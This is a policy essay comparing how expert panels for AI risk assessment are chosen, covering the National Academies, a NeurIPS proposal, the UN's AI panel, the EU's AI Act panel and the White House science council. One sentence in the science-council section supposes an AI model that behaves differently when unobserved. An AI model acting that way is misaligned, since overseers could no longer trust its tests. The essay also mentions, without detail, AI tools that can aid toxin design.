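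The committee concentrated on AI tools built for biology, such as models that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. It found that these tools could already help someone design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, but that no available tool could design an entirely new virus and the data needed to train one didn't yet exist. Anyone with a dangerous design would still have to make it work in a laboratory, which remained difficult. The committee advised the government to watch for new data or abilities that would change these findings, and to keep investing in the tools because they can speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

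President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the academies still published the report two months later. A committee of White House appointees might not have lasted that long. This is decent evidence that an outside body can protect a study from a change of government, but the new administration had little reason to suppress this one, because the findings were mostly reassuring about the near future.

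The study also shows how quickly such findings can date. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of these viruses worked. The result moved the boundary the committee had drawn, only six months after the study was published and nearly two years after Biden ordered it. It didn't refute the committee, because the researchers started from a well-known virus that is harmless to people.

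A study of one risk is also much narrower than an assessment of frontier AI as a whole. Of the hosts Pouget and colleagues consider for the broader assessment, the International Science Council is the closest to an academy. They think it is less geopolitically contentious than the alternatives but has weaker funding. Its members include scientific bodies in both the United States and China, so it could probably recruit reviewers from both countries without either government having to nominate them. The work would still need funding every year, and if that came from a few governments, sceptics would raise the same questions about influence.

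### Letting an outside body screen the candidates

Governments that want to keep some control over the choice could let an outside body screen the candidates and then appoint the reviewers themselves. The best-documented proposal of this kind comes from nutrition.

Every five years, the US Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services publish dietary guidelines. The departments choose the expert committee that first reviews the science. After a dispute over the 2015 edition, Congress asked the National Academies to review the process. The first volume of the resulting report, *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), covered how the committee is selected.

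It recommended that the departments pay a third party to review the nominations, publish the provisional list of members for comment, and explain how they identified and managed conflicts of interest. The secretaries of the two departments would still have made the final choice.

The departments did not adopt the advice on outside screening when they appointed their next committee, in 2019, and their own staff continued to review the candidates. They kept control of the screening but gave up some chance of reassuring critics. Governments seem reluctant to give up that control even over dietary advice, and a government with an AI industry to protect would presumably be more reluctant.

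It's also unclear how much the screening would have achieved. An outside body can remove unqualified candidates and those with serious conflicts of interest. But if it then submits sixty good candidates for twenty seats, a secretary can still pick the twenty who worry him least. For screening to make much difference, the outside body would have to send a short list, or the government would have to explain publicly why it passed over the highest-ranked candidates.

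Academies also have a stake in this advice, because they are obvious candidates to do the screening. The advice may still be right, but that stake is a reason to want evidence from a country that has tried it.

### The NeurIPS proposal

The outside body could also be a research conference. NeurIPS is one of the main annual conferences for AI research, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University proposes that the conference organise AI scientists to work out what they agree on.

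Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. He thinks the *International AI Safety Report* synthesises evidence better than anything else available, and should stick to that because the work already takes more than a hundred people many months. It can record where experts already agree, but it isn't set up to bring them to agreement. He thinks the international AI summits can't build that agreement either, because they are too political and give scientists too small a role.

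He suggests that NeurIPS try three inexpensive experiments. A standing working group could meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that try to settle disputes, for example by analysing why studies conflict. The conference could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after, to see how much they really disagree. If the experiments went badly, NeurIPS could drop the idea.

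Bommasani's proposal would start with technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which tests of AI models deserve trust and how a law should decide which models it covers. Biden's order used the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and some would combine them with other measures. Bommasani would leave aside whether governments should regulate AI at all, because that depends on people's values as well as on the science.

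He expects some researchers to object that policy isn't the conference's business, and answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and has often widened its scope. To any who say the field is too divided, he replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things.

The harder problem is funding. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends extensively on the AI industry for money and that industry people are prominent among its leaders and attendees. He thinks the conference can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review, which seems optimistic. The conference can replace a reviewer who has a conflict over a paper, but no replacement is available if the conference itself depends on the companies whose products the working group is discussing.

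He also says little about who would choose the working group, beyond wanting it to include leaders in the field and specialists in AI policy. If the conference's leadership chose the members, its industry ties would matter even more. The National Academies' procedure could help, because an organization doesn't need to be an academy to use it. NeurIPS could publish a provisional list of members, take comments on it, and ask an unrelated scientific society to pick the reviewers.

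Consensus has a further drawback for a report on risk. Bommasani notes that the IPCC's critics accuse it of playing down extreme possibilities, because scientists find it easier to agree on the likely outcome. In AI, too, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A conference that published only what its members agreed on might therefore leave out the risks a government most needed to know about. Bommasani admires how the IPCC records uncertainty and dissent but proposes no specific remedy for this problem.

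### Do academies depend too much on government money?

Federal agencies pay for a large part of the National Academies' work. Section 15 stops an agency from controlling a committee, but it doesn't oblige the agency to order another study. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of the academies' contracts, and the academies cut a large number of jobs. The academies know that an unwelcome report could lose them more funding.

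In ordinary times, an academy can risk annoying one client because it has many others, which a government's own panel does not. This protection is much weaker when a president is unhappy with the academies as a whole.

Academies can pay for some studies with their own money. In August 2025, after the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the National Academies started a study of the evidence and paid for it themselves. They published it in September and concluded that the finding was sound. This example comes from climate science rather than AI, but it suggests that academies can still displease the government when they think the subject is important enough. They can't do it often, though. A regular assessment of AI risk would need an endowment, or several sponsors with multi-year contracts that none could easily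 cancel.

### Speed and openness

The climate study also shows that academies can work quickly, since it took them about six weeks. But scientists had studied its subject for decades, and the committee could start from an earlier finding. The study of AI and biology took about sixteen months from the president's order to publication, and a report on frontier AI that took as long would describe models that companies had already replaced.

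Much of the delay comes from steps that protect independence, such as agreeing on the task, vetting the members and reviewing the draft. An academy could save time by vetting a standing committee once and having it issue short updates. But the same people would then serve for several years, so a bad choice at the start would do more harm.

*Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, a magazine that the National Academies help to publish, argues that reforms meant to make expert panels more open and less prone to bias may be weakening their advice. Someone who works on AI safety inside a company might speak more freely in a closed meeting, and a good candidate might decline to serve rather than face 20 days of public comment on her suitability. But the case for academies depends on their fear of being caught choosing badly, and a less open procedure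 would make bad choices harder to detect.

### Established names

Academies elect members largely for past achievements, and they may look for reviewers among people they know. Because frontier AI is a young field, this could leave out many of the people who understand it best.

Research on citations gives the worry some support. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, looked at 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. In every field, a small group of scientists accounted for a large share of the citations. To check whether these scientists were cited more because their topics were more relevant, the researchers paired climate-modelling papers by members of the group with papers by others on very similar subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the group's papers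 and 28.1% of the others.

The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap. They matched the papers by subject but not by quality, so better papers could also explain some of it. Still, an organisation that looks for experts among the names it already cites will probably keep finding the same people.

AI seems less concentrated so far. When Asatani and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, 0.62% of the climate-modelling scientists whom these organisations cited accounted for 30% of the cited work. In data science and AI the figure was 3.5%, and the leading scientists did not form a single close network of collaborators. This could mean that academies have a wider choice of AI experts, or only that the field is too new for a small group to dominate it. In either case it would be sensible to widen the search now, before reviews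 come to depend on the same few dozen people.

Academy committees can also include non-members, and the National Academies' committees usually do, so the problem comes more from habit than from rules. An academy could reserve some places for early-career researchers, or ask bodies that know the field better, such as NeurIPS, to suggest names.

### Conflicts that an academy missed

The National Academies' most awkward case is their large 2016 study of genetically engineered crops, which found no good evidence that these crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones. In *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (2017), Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's twenty members had at least one financial conflict of interest, and that the academies' report disclosed none of them. The conflicts included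 research money from companies and patents in the field. Krimsky and Schwab also pointed out that the academies themselves had received money from biotechnology companies.

The academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy, and that it was unfair to judge the committee by Krimsky and Schwab's own definition of a conflict. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes genetically engineered crops, so the critics had an interest too. Krimsky and Schwab also didn't show that any member's conflict had changed a finding.

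Even so, the academies' reply isn't very reassuring. If all six members complied with the policy, it allowed nearly a third of the committee to have ties that many readers would have wanted to know about. The public could comment on the provisional members, but couldn't object to patents or grants they hadn't been told about.

The same thing could easily happen with AI, where companies fund much of the university research and often supply the computing power. An academy could reduce the risk by publishing its reviewers' research funding and patents alongside their names, even when it finds no conflict of interest. This would deter some candidates, but Krimsky and Schwab worked largely from public records, and someone will probably investigate the first academy committee on frontier AI in the same way.

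## The case for an open call and a shared decision

The National Academies appointed their committee on genetically engineered crops without needing another body's approval, and critics later found that its members had ties to industry. People who favour an open call would publish the criteria, let anyone apply, and have different bodies screen the candidates, draw up the list and make the appointments, so that the choice doesn't depend on one body, however good its reputation.

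An open call and a shared decision should make a panel harder to pack. A scientist whose government dislikes her work can put herself forward. Officials who prefer familiar names also have to read applications from people they don't know, and will find it awkward to reject someone who plainly meets the published criteria. If one body draws up the list of candidates and another votes on it, anyone who wants a compliant panel has to win over both.

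A shared decision can work even if neither side is impartial. UN officials may prefer candidates who think well of the UN, and governments may prefer their own citizens. As long as they want different things, each has a reason to block the other's favourites.

But the argument fails if one body makes nearly all the choices and the others just confirm them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best available test of whether that happens.

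### How states agreed on the UN panel's rules

The UN began with a more complicated design. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a March 2025 draft with two main bodies. The General Assembly would have elected a forty-person advisory committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a separate committee of twenty experts.

The negotiators then argued about how much say governments should have in the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose channel for guiding the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed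 protection from big technology companies.

The result was resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created a single panel of forty, with an open call for members.

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to choose members for their outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a company or university, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

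Finally, he had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The phrase looks like a compromise in which developing countries got state nominations mentioned and richer countries avoided promising nominees a seat.

Under the nationality limit, no country can hold more than a twentieth of the seats. This protects well against a single government but not against several acting together. The affiliation limit has the same weakness. Google can't have three employees on the panel, but Google, Meta and Microsoft could have two each.

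### From 2,600 applications to forty names

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) was open for about five weeks. It listed fields of expertise ranging from machine learning and AI security to agriculture, economics and international law. Candidates filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages, in English.

The position is unpaid, which probably put off some good candidates. Bengio has said that most members attend two or three meetings a week. A researcher whose employer counts the work as part of her job can accept more easily than one who has to fit it around a full teaching load.

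At least one government also set up its own screening of applicants to the call. The University of Jijel's *Call for applications* (2025), a notice to researchers in Algeria, asked for at least seven applications from each regional group of universities by 20 October. The higher education ministry would validate them before the candidates applied online. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* (2025) described the same "national validation step". The UN hadn't asked for this, and Algerians could still have applied directly, but someone at a public university might hesitate to bypass the ministry. No Algerian got a seat. Other governments may have done the same less openly, so governments had probably screened some of the 2,600 applications before the UN received them.

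According to Newsday, Secretary-General Guterres described the screening that followed as an independent review. The three bodies that did it are independent of any single government, but all belong to the UN system. One of them, the UN's digital office, works for Guterres, who then wrote the list. That office also had a role in presenting the list, and it now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to the digital office and had looked for support from a wider group of UN bodies.

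On 4 February 2026 Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, announced the forty names. Lennon reports in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* that Gill said the experts had globally recognised expertise in AI and that geography and gender were also considered. The UN's FAQ gives a similar explanation, repeating the criteria from the resolution. The table compares what the UN has made public about each step with what its account doesn't explain.

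| Step | What the UN made public | Not explained in the UN's account |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Fields of expertise, criteria, limits on nationality and affiliation | How much each criterion counted |
| Applications | More than 2,600, from over 140 countries | How many had a government's nomination |
| Screening | The three bodies that did it | How they scored candidates, and how many passed |
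| Secretary-General's list | The forty names | Why he preferred them to others who had passed |
| General Assembly vote | The result and the speeches | Nothing important |
| Election of co-chairs on 3 March | The two winners | Who else stood, and the number of votes |

Narrowing the applications to a list of forty is the step that matters most, because it eliminated nearly all the unsuccessful candidates. Outsiders can check from the list that no country has more than two members, but they can't check whether the forty had more "outstanding expertise" than the people who were rejected. Many other lists of forty could have met the criteria equally well.

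Suppose two Brazilian professors of machine learning with similar records applied, and Brazil's government had nominated one of them. "Due consideration" could mean that the nomination broke the tie, that an official noted it but did nothing more, or that nominees had priority from the start. The panel is mostly the product of an open call if nominations only broke ties, and closer to government nomination if nominees had priority. Ukraine's delegate identified the Russian member as Russia's nominee, but the UN hasn't said how many panel members governments nominated, so readers can't tell which reading is closer to the truth.

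The UN has some good reasons for discretion. Unsuccessful candidates may not want their names published, and governments would probably have lobbied over a public shortlist. But the UN could publish the scoring sheet and the number of candidates who passed each stage, including how many were state nominees, without embarrassing anyone. That would also give a future Secretary-General less room to favour nominees quietly.

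### Who got the seats

Nineteen of the members are women and 21 are men, and they come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each. The biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* also show where members work, which makes the panel look a little less global. Eight members hold posts at American universities, but only two of them sit on the panel as US nationals. The other six come from Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Four of the eight members from African countries hold posts at universities in Europe or North America.

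A Senegalese professor at Princeton is probably freer to contradict Senegal's government than one in Dakar, though she may know less about how AI is changing Dakar's schools. A limit on nationality treats them the same. If the aim is to bring in knowledge of different places, the UN could also consider where candidates live and work.

The panel has more people from industry than the negotiators' shared worry about big technology companies might suggest. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Their biographies list Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce as their employers. The resolution allowed this, because candidates had to disclose their interests but didn't have to be free of them. The choice is defensible, because a panel without anyone from the companies would know less about how they build and test their systems. But giving company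 employees four of the forty seats was a deliberate decision about balance, and the UN hasn't explained how it chose that number.

### The vote and the objections

The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, and so did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). This is the best evidence for a shared decision, because it's hard to imagine any of these governments voting for a panel that one of the others had picked alone.

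The United States asked for the vote. According to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a summary by the UN information office UNRIC, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. A better way of choosing members can't answer this objection, since someone who thinks the UN shouldn't assess AI will object to any list. The usual reply is that the panel can't make rules or recommend policies, so it takes no authority from anyone. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the vote and argued that those countries need a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Nobody had called for a vote on the resolution that created the panel, which also weakens the American case a little.

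The American delegate also complained that the selection was not transparent, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". The panel has two Chinese members and one Russian, who would be heavily outnumbered even if all three took instructions from their governments. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, because the UN has explained so little. The Trump administration would probably have opposed the panel anyway, but the UN could have removed this objection with little effort.

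Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for what the bank calls human-centric AI, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The panel's formal answer is that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their conflicts of interest.

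Ties to a state aren't unusual on the panel. Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. A rule that excluded Neznamov for his official connections would have to address theirs too. Ukraine has an obvious reason to see a Russian official's ties differently, but the resolution contains no rule that distinguishes his ties from theirs.

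Because the list was closed, Ukraine could only accept Neznamov, vote against him along with 39 people it did not object to, or abstain, as it did. The US Senate shares the choice of federal judges with the president, but it can reject one nominee and confirm the next. The General Assembly could not reject individual candidates, so it had a weaker share in the decision.

A public comment period would be safer than letting states veto individual names. Russia and Ukraine might veto each other's experts, as might the United States and China, leaving only candidates nobody felt strongly about. The National Academies take comments on a provisional committee for 20 days, whereas the UN announced its list eight days before the vote. With a month's notice and a promise to reply, the Secretary-General could have answered Ukraine's concern, or replaced Neznamov, before the vote.

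The UK voted for the list, but its delegate urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make these procedures public.

### Has the panel published its procedures?

The members of the UN's AI panel had to write these procedures themselves because governments couldn't agree on them. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all the member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke says that governments settled for a vague resolution on the AI panel out of political expediency and left its leaders to fill in the rest. Leaving the rules to the panel keeps states from writing ones that suit them, but it lets the members decide how strictly to police their own conflicts of interest.

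Bengio and Ressa explained some of the panel's rules to the General Assembly on 19 June. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), members ranked and chose the working groups they wanted to join, and the whole panel picked the seven themes. Everyone could attend the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions.

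At the end, each member could read the whole report and sign off or refuse. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report, but nobody refused. Bengio stressed that no member could veto the majority's view. This is quite a good rule, because a member under pressure from a government or employer can register a dissent but can't hold up the text.

The European Union's delegate asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members keep updating their disclosures, and that the panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. She said members also raise concerns about undue influence with one another. She didn't mention a rule on when a member has to stand aside.

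So the panel has partly met the UK's request, but a spoken summary leaves out details that readers need to check whether the members followed their own rules. On 8 July, a week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, were still asking the panel to publish its methods.

### Outside reviewers for the 2027 report

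In the process that Bengio described, the forty members both wrote and reviewed the preliminary report. They checked one another's chapters, which is useful, but a panel that works together for months can come to share the same blind spots. A full outside review would have been difficult because the members had about five months from their appointment to publication.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more time for its next report, which is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. In June, Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel promises consultations and engagement with the scientific community, but gives no criteria for choosing the people involved. The resolution says only that the panel may consult outside experts "informally".

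The forty could therefore pick their outside reviewers by private invitation, which would be odd given that they got their own seats through an open call. Any danger that a small circle will choose its friends applies at least as much to reviewers whom nobody else has to approve. Adopting the IPCC's open sign-up for reviewers would be an easy fix. It would attract some poor reviews as well as good ones, and the secretariat would need enough staff to sort them. Still, reviewing is a smaller commitment than a three-year seat, and an open sign-up could bring in some of the 2,600 who applied.

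### A council of states beside a committee of experts

Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a different way to share the decision. Their proposal, published through an Oxford University programme on AI governance, would have given states and scientists separate bodies, each with some power over the other.

The General Assembly would elect forty countries to an advisory council for three years. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, and the rest would be open to any country. By custom, the leading AI countries would always be included. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would do the scientific work. Anyone could apply under criteria set by the UN's digital office, which would then propose a slate for the council to approve. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 countries that appoints a technical commission.

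The proposal would bar experts with direct ties to government or industry, meaning current employees of either and anyone who earns significant money from them as a consultant. Former employees could still join, so an engineer who left an AI company in March could apply in April. The rule would have excluded at least six members of the actual UN panel: Neznamov, the four at US technology companies, and the chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing. Excluding them would have prevented Ukraine's objection.

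To avoid losing the companies' knowledge altogether, Morse and colleagues would allow up to three people with industry ties on each of four working groups. They would also create an advisory council for industry and another for civil society. Either could add a footnote to the report if all its members agreed. People from companies would contribute what they know but would not vote on the main findings.

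The council of states would have a fuller share in the choice than the General Assembly did, because forty governments that meet three times a year can examine twenty names much more carefully than 193 governments can examine forty in an afternoon. But the digital office would still decide who reached the slate, so the least visible step in the UN's existing process would stay much the same.

Any country on the council could also add a dissenting footnote to the report, and two-thirds of them, or 27 countries, could rewrite the experts' language. Morse and colleagues argue that governments will take more notice of a report they have approved, and that a two-thirds vote is faster than the IPCC's search for consensus. However, the countries best placed to judge a finding about frontier AI could be outvoted, or 27 governments courting investment from AI companies could tone down a warning. In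 this respect the actual UN panel is freer than the Oxford design, although its members are less strictly independent.

An arrangement could combine the stronger part of each. A council of states could question the candidates and approve the committee under the proposal's rules on outside ties, then add footnotes to the report but not otherwise change it. Some governments would probably find this less attractive, since the power to amend the report would give them the most reason to accept it.

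### The European Union's panel

The European Union has also used an open call, but the European Commission alone chose the experts. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the people who enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI and alerts the AI Office, part of the Commission, to new risks. This work is closer to regular advice than to a single published assessment, but the Commission still had to decide which experts to trust.

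The European Commission invited applications for its AI scientific panel in the summer of 2025, with a deadline of 14 September. It wanted 60 members for a renewable term of two years, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI scientific panel*. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, relevant expertise, and independence from any AI provider. Four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA).

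The European Commission's (2025) call contains a further rule on nationality. Each of the 27 EU countries, and each of the three EFTA countries in the European Economic Area, should have between one and three members. If every country had a suitable candidate, the minimum of one each would fill 30 of the 60 seats. The rule allows exceptions where a country has no qualified applicant or where the quota would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

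Small countries can thus have someone on the panel even if their governments never nominate anyone. That answers much of the fairness argument for government nomination, though it makes selection less flexible. Estonia gets at least one seat if a suitable Estonian applies, and Germany gets no more than three even if it has ten of the best candidates. The UN panel has a maximum for each country but no minimum, because forty seats can't cover 193 member states.

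The EU also pays its experts, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* (2025). A panel that excludes company employees and pays nothing will lean towards people with secure academic jobs, and an independent researcher may not be able to afford to join.

The weak point is that the Commission wrote the criteria, received the applications, makes the appointments and enforces the law on which the panel advises. An official who expected trouble from a strict panel could pick sixty lenient experts who met every published requirement. Anyone can look up where a member works, so breaches of the ban on ties to AI providers are easy to spot, but outsiders cannot easily see whether the Commission preferred candidates who agreed with it.

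## The case for letting the commissioning government choose its own advisers

The European Commission kept the choice of experts to itself, but it published criteria and let anyone apply. A US president doesn't have to do either and can ask anyone they trust for advice on AI.

The argument for letting a government choose its own advisers is mostly about accountability. If someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, voters will blame the government, not the academy or UN office that picked its experts. It seems fair that whoever takes the blame should choose whom to consult. A president who dislikes advisers chosen by others can also ignore them and ask friends instead, and then nobody outside will know whose advice the president took.

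The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in June 2025, in a case about the Preventive Services Task Force, the volunteer experts who decide which preventive care most insurers must cover in full. The Court upheld how members are appointed, largely because the health secretary can remove them and review their recommendations, so an official who answers to the president remains responsible. An AI risk assessment doesn't bind anyone as the panel's decisions bind insurers. The panel's later history also shows how a government can use its power over advisers. In May 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the panel's chair and vice chair, having already replaced the whole federal vaccine committee. According to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*, he then filled eight of the panel's 16 seats, at a time when it had not met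 for a year.

Secrecy is another reason for a government to choose its own advisers. Some of the best evidence on AI risk is classified or commercially sensitive, and a government won't show a foreign scientist how a model could help attack its power grid. The *International AI Safety Report* is written without test results that advisers with security clearances could read. This access is more of an advantage over an international panel than over a national academy, whose committee members can get clearances too.

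A government that chooses alone can also skip the call for candidates, the screening and the vote, though this may not save much time at first. President Trump re-established his science council in January 2025 and named its first members fourteen months later, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The UN took less than six months to go from a resolution to appointing forty experts. A government saves time later, because it can give a standing council a new question straight away.

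Staff at AI companies work with models months before release and know which safety tests went badly. A president can appoint them as advisers without worrying about an academy's conflict-of-interest rules.

Defenders can add that academies and universities have their own interests. Trump's order on the council claims that "ideological dogmas" have distorted science and weakened public trust in it. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that "too much of our research enterprise has come to serve itself", according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Director Defends Plan to Overhaul Federal Research Funding*. He was talking about research funding, but someone who believes this about universities is unlikely to want them to choose the government's advisers.

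These arguments are stronger for advice about what to do than for assessments of what is true. A president who wants to beat China in AI may properly look for advisers who share that goal. But the election result has no bearing on whether a safety test would catch a model that behaves differently when nobody is watching. An adviser he chose because she shares his goals could still be right about the test, but readers with other goals have less reason to believe her.

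A government can choose its advisers alone and still get an assessment that others respect. The UK did so when it picked Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* and left the text to him and his writers. If the US president similarly promised to leave the text of a report to his own council, the choice of members would matter less.

### Who sits on the president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) can have up to 24 members. The order establishing it, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), names the president's science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as co-chairs. The president appoints the outside members, who should have "diverse perspectives and expertise". The order gives no one else a say in choosing them. Members are unpaid, and the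 order sets no fixed term.

Trump named the first 13 members of the council on 25 March 2026, with Kratsios and the venture capitalist David Sacks as co-chairs. Sacks has since stepped down as AI adviser but still co-chairs the council. The table draws mainly on the trade magazine R&D World (2026), which details the members' business interests.

| Members | Main affiliation | Business interest in AI |
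|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su, Michael Dell | Nvidia, AMD, Dell Technologies | Their companies sell chips and servers for AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin | Meta, Google | Their companies build frontier AI |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle | It has a partnership with OpenAI worth over $300 billion across five years |
| Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam | Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm | Their funds invest in AI; Andreessen's has stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral |
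| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Oklo, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centres could buy the nuclear power they are developing |
| David Friedberg | The Production Board | No obvious direct interest; it invests in farming and biotechnology |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | No obvious direct interest; he co-founded a quantum computing company |

So eleven of the thirteen have a clear business interest in the growth of AI, and for some it is enormous. Nvidia's revenue last year was $216 billion, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI.

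Earlier presidents also appointed business people, but alongside many more academics. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counts eight university scientists among the 15 people who served in Trump's first term. Most of the others were heads of research or chief technology officers rather than chief executives. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* instead counts seven academics among 13 members of that council, and 19 among 28 under President Biden. The new council has one academic, Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics.

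The switch from research heads to chief executives weakens the argument about company knowledge. The person who knows what went wrong in last week's safety test is probably an engineer several levels below the chief executive. Brin may be an exception, since he came out of retirement in 2023 to lead Google's work on AI.

The balance could still change, because the president has as many as eleven seats left to fill. In March the White House promised more appointments "in the near future", but as of early November he doesn't appear to have made any.

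### What critics and defenders say about the members

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, stated the main objection in a comment quoted by R&D World: "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." Several members run companies that the federal government regulates, and Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

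The point about credentials is too harsh. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have MIT doctorates in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and plasma physics, respectively. The National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the academy. An academy asked to propose names might well have suggested some of the same people, though probably not so many executives. Twenty of the 30 members of Biden's council belonged to one of the National Academies.

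Sacks defended the appointments by calling the members "thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology", according to NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*. Kratsios similarly described the council as uniting "America's brightest minds". Neither remark rebuts the charge about conflicts of interest, since accomplished members can still own shares that give them a conflict.

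A better defence is that presidents have always done this. Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, told Nature that the council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, and that this group is "about what you would expect" from Trump. Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under President Obama, has said much the same about the councils in general. If so, the council is not a neutral panel under any president, and readers can allow for its leanings as they would with a report from a ministry.

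The government can also influence the companies. Losing an unpaid seat would hardly trouble Zuckerberg or Huang, but Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its most advanced chips to China, Meta faces regulatory proceedings, and Google is defending several competition cases. Executives at such companies may hesitate to sign a report that embarrasses the president, even if they fully agree with it, whereas a professor without federal grants would have less to fear.

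### A risk report from a council chosen for another purpose

The council's original aim was to "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). That aim had little to do with AI risk. When Sacks became co-chair, he said "the President wants to keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech", according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*.

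Gold reports that on 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force agreed to ask this council for its report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Trump had picked the council's members nearly seven months earlier, so he probably didn't choose them to play down the risks, though he didn't choose them for their knowledge of those risks either.

Biosecurity is the clearest gap. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that the council had no biologist. His concern then was the neglect of biotechnology, but the same thirteen people now have to judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

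The council's members will have help. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. The council can also set up technical advisory groups in consultation with its co-chairs, who can request security clearances for the groups' members. It could fill most of the gap by recruiting a few virologists and computer security researchers and publishing their names. Whether it does so would also be a good test of how seriously the White House takes the report. As of early November, the White House had not announced who would write the report.

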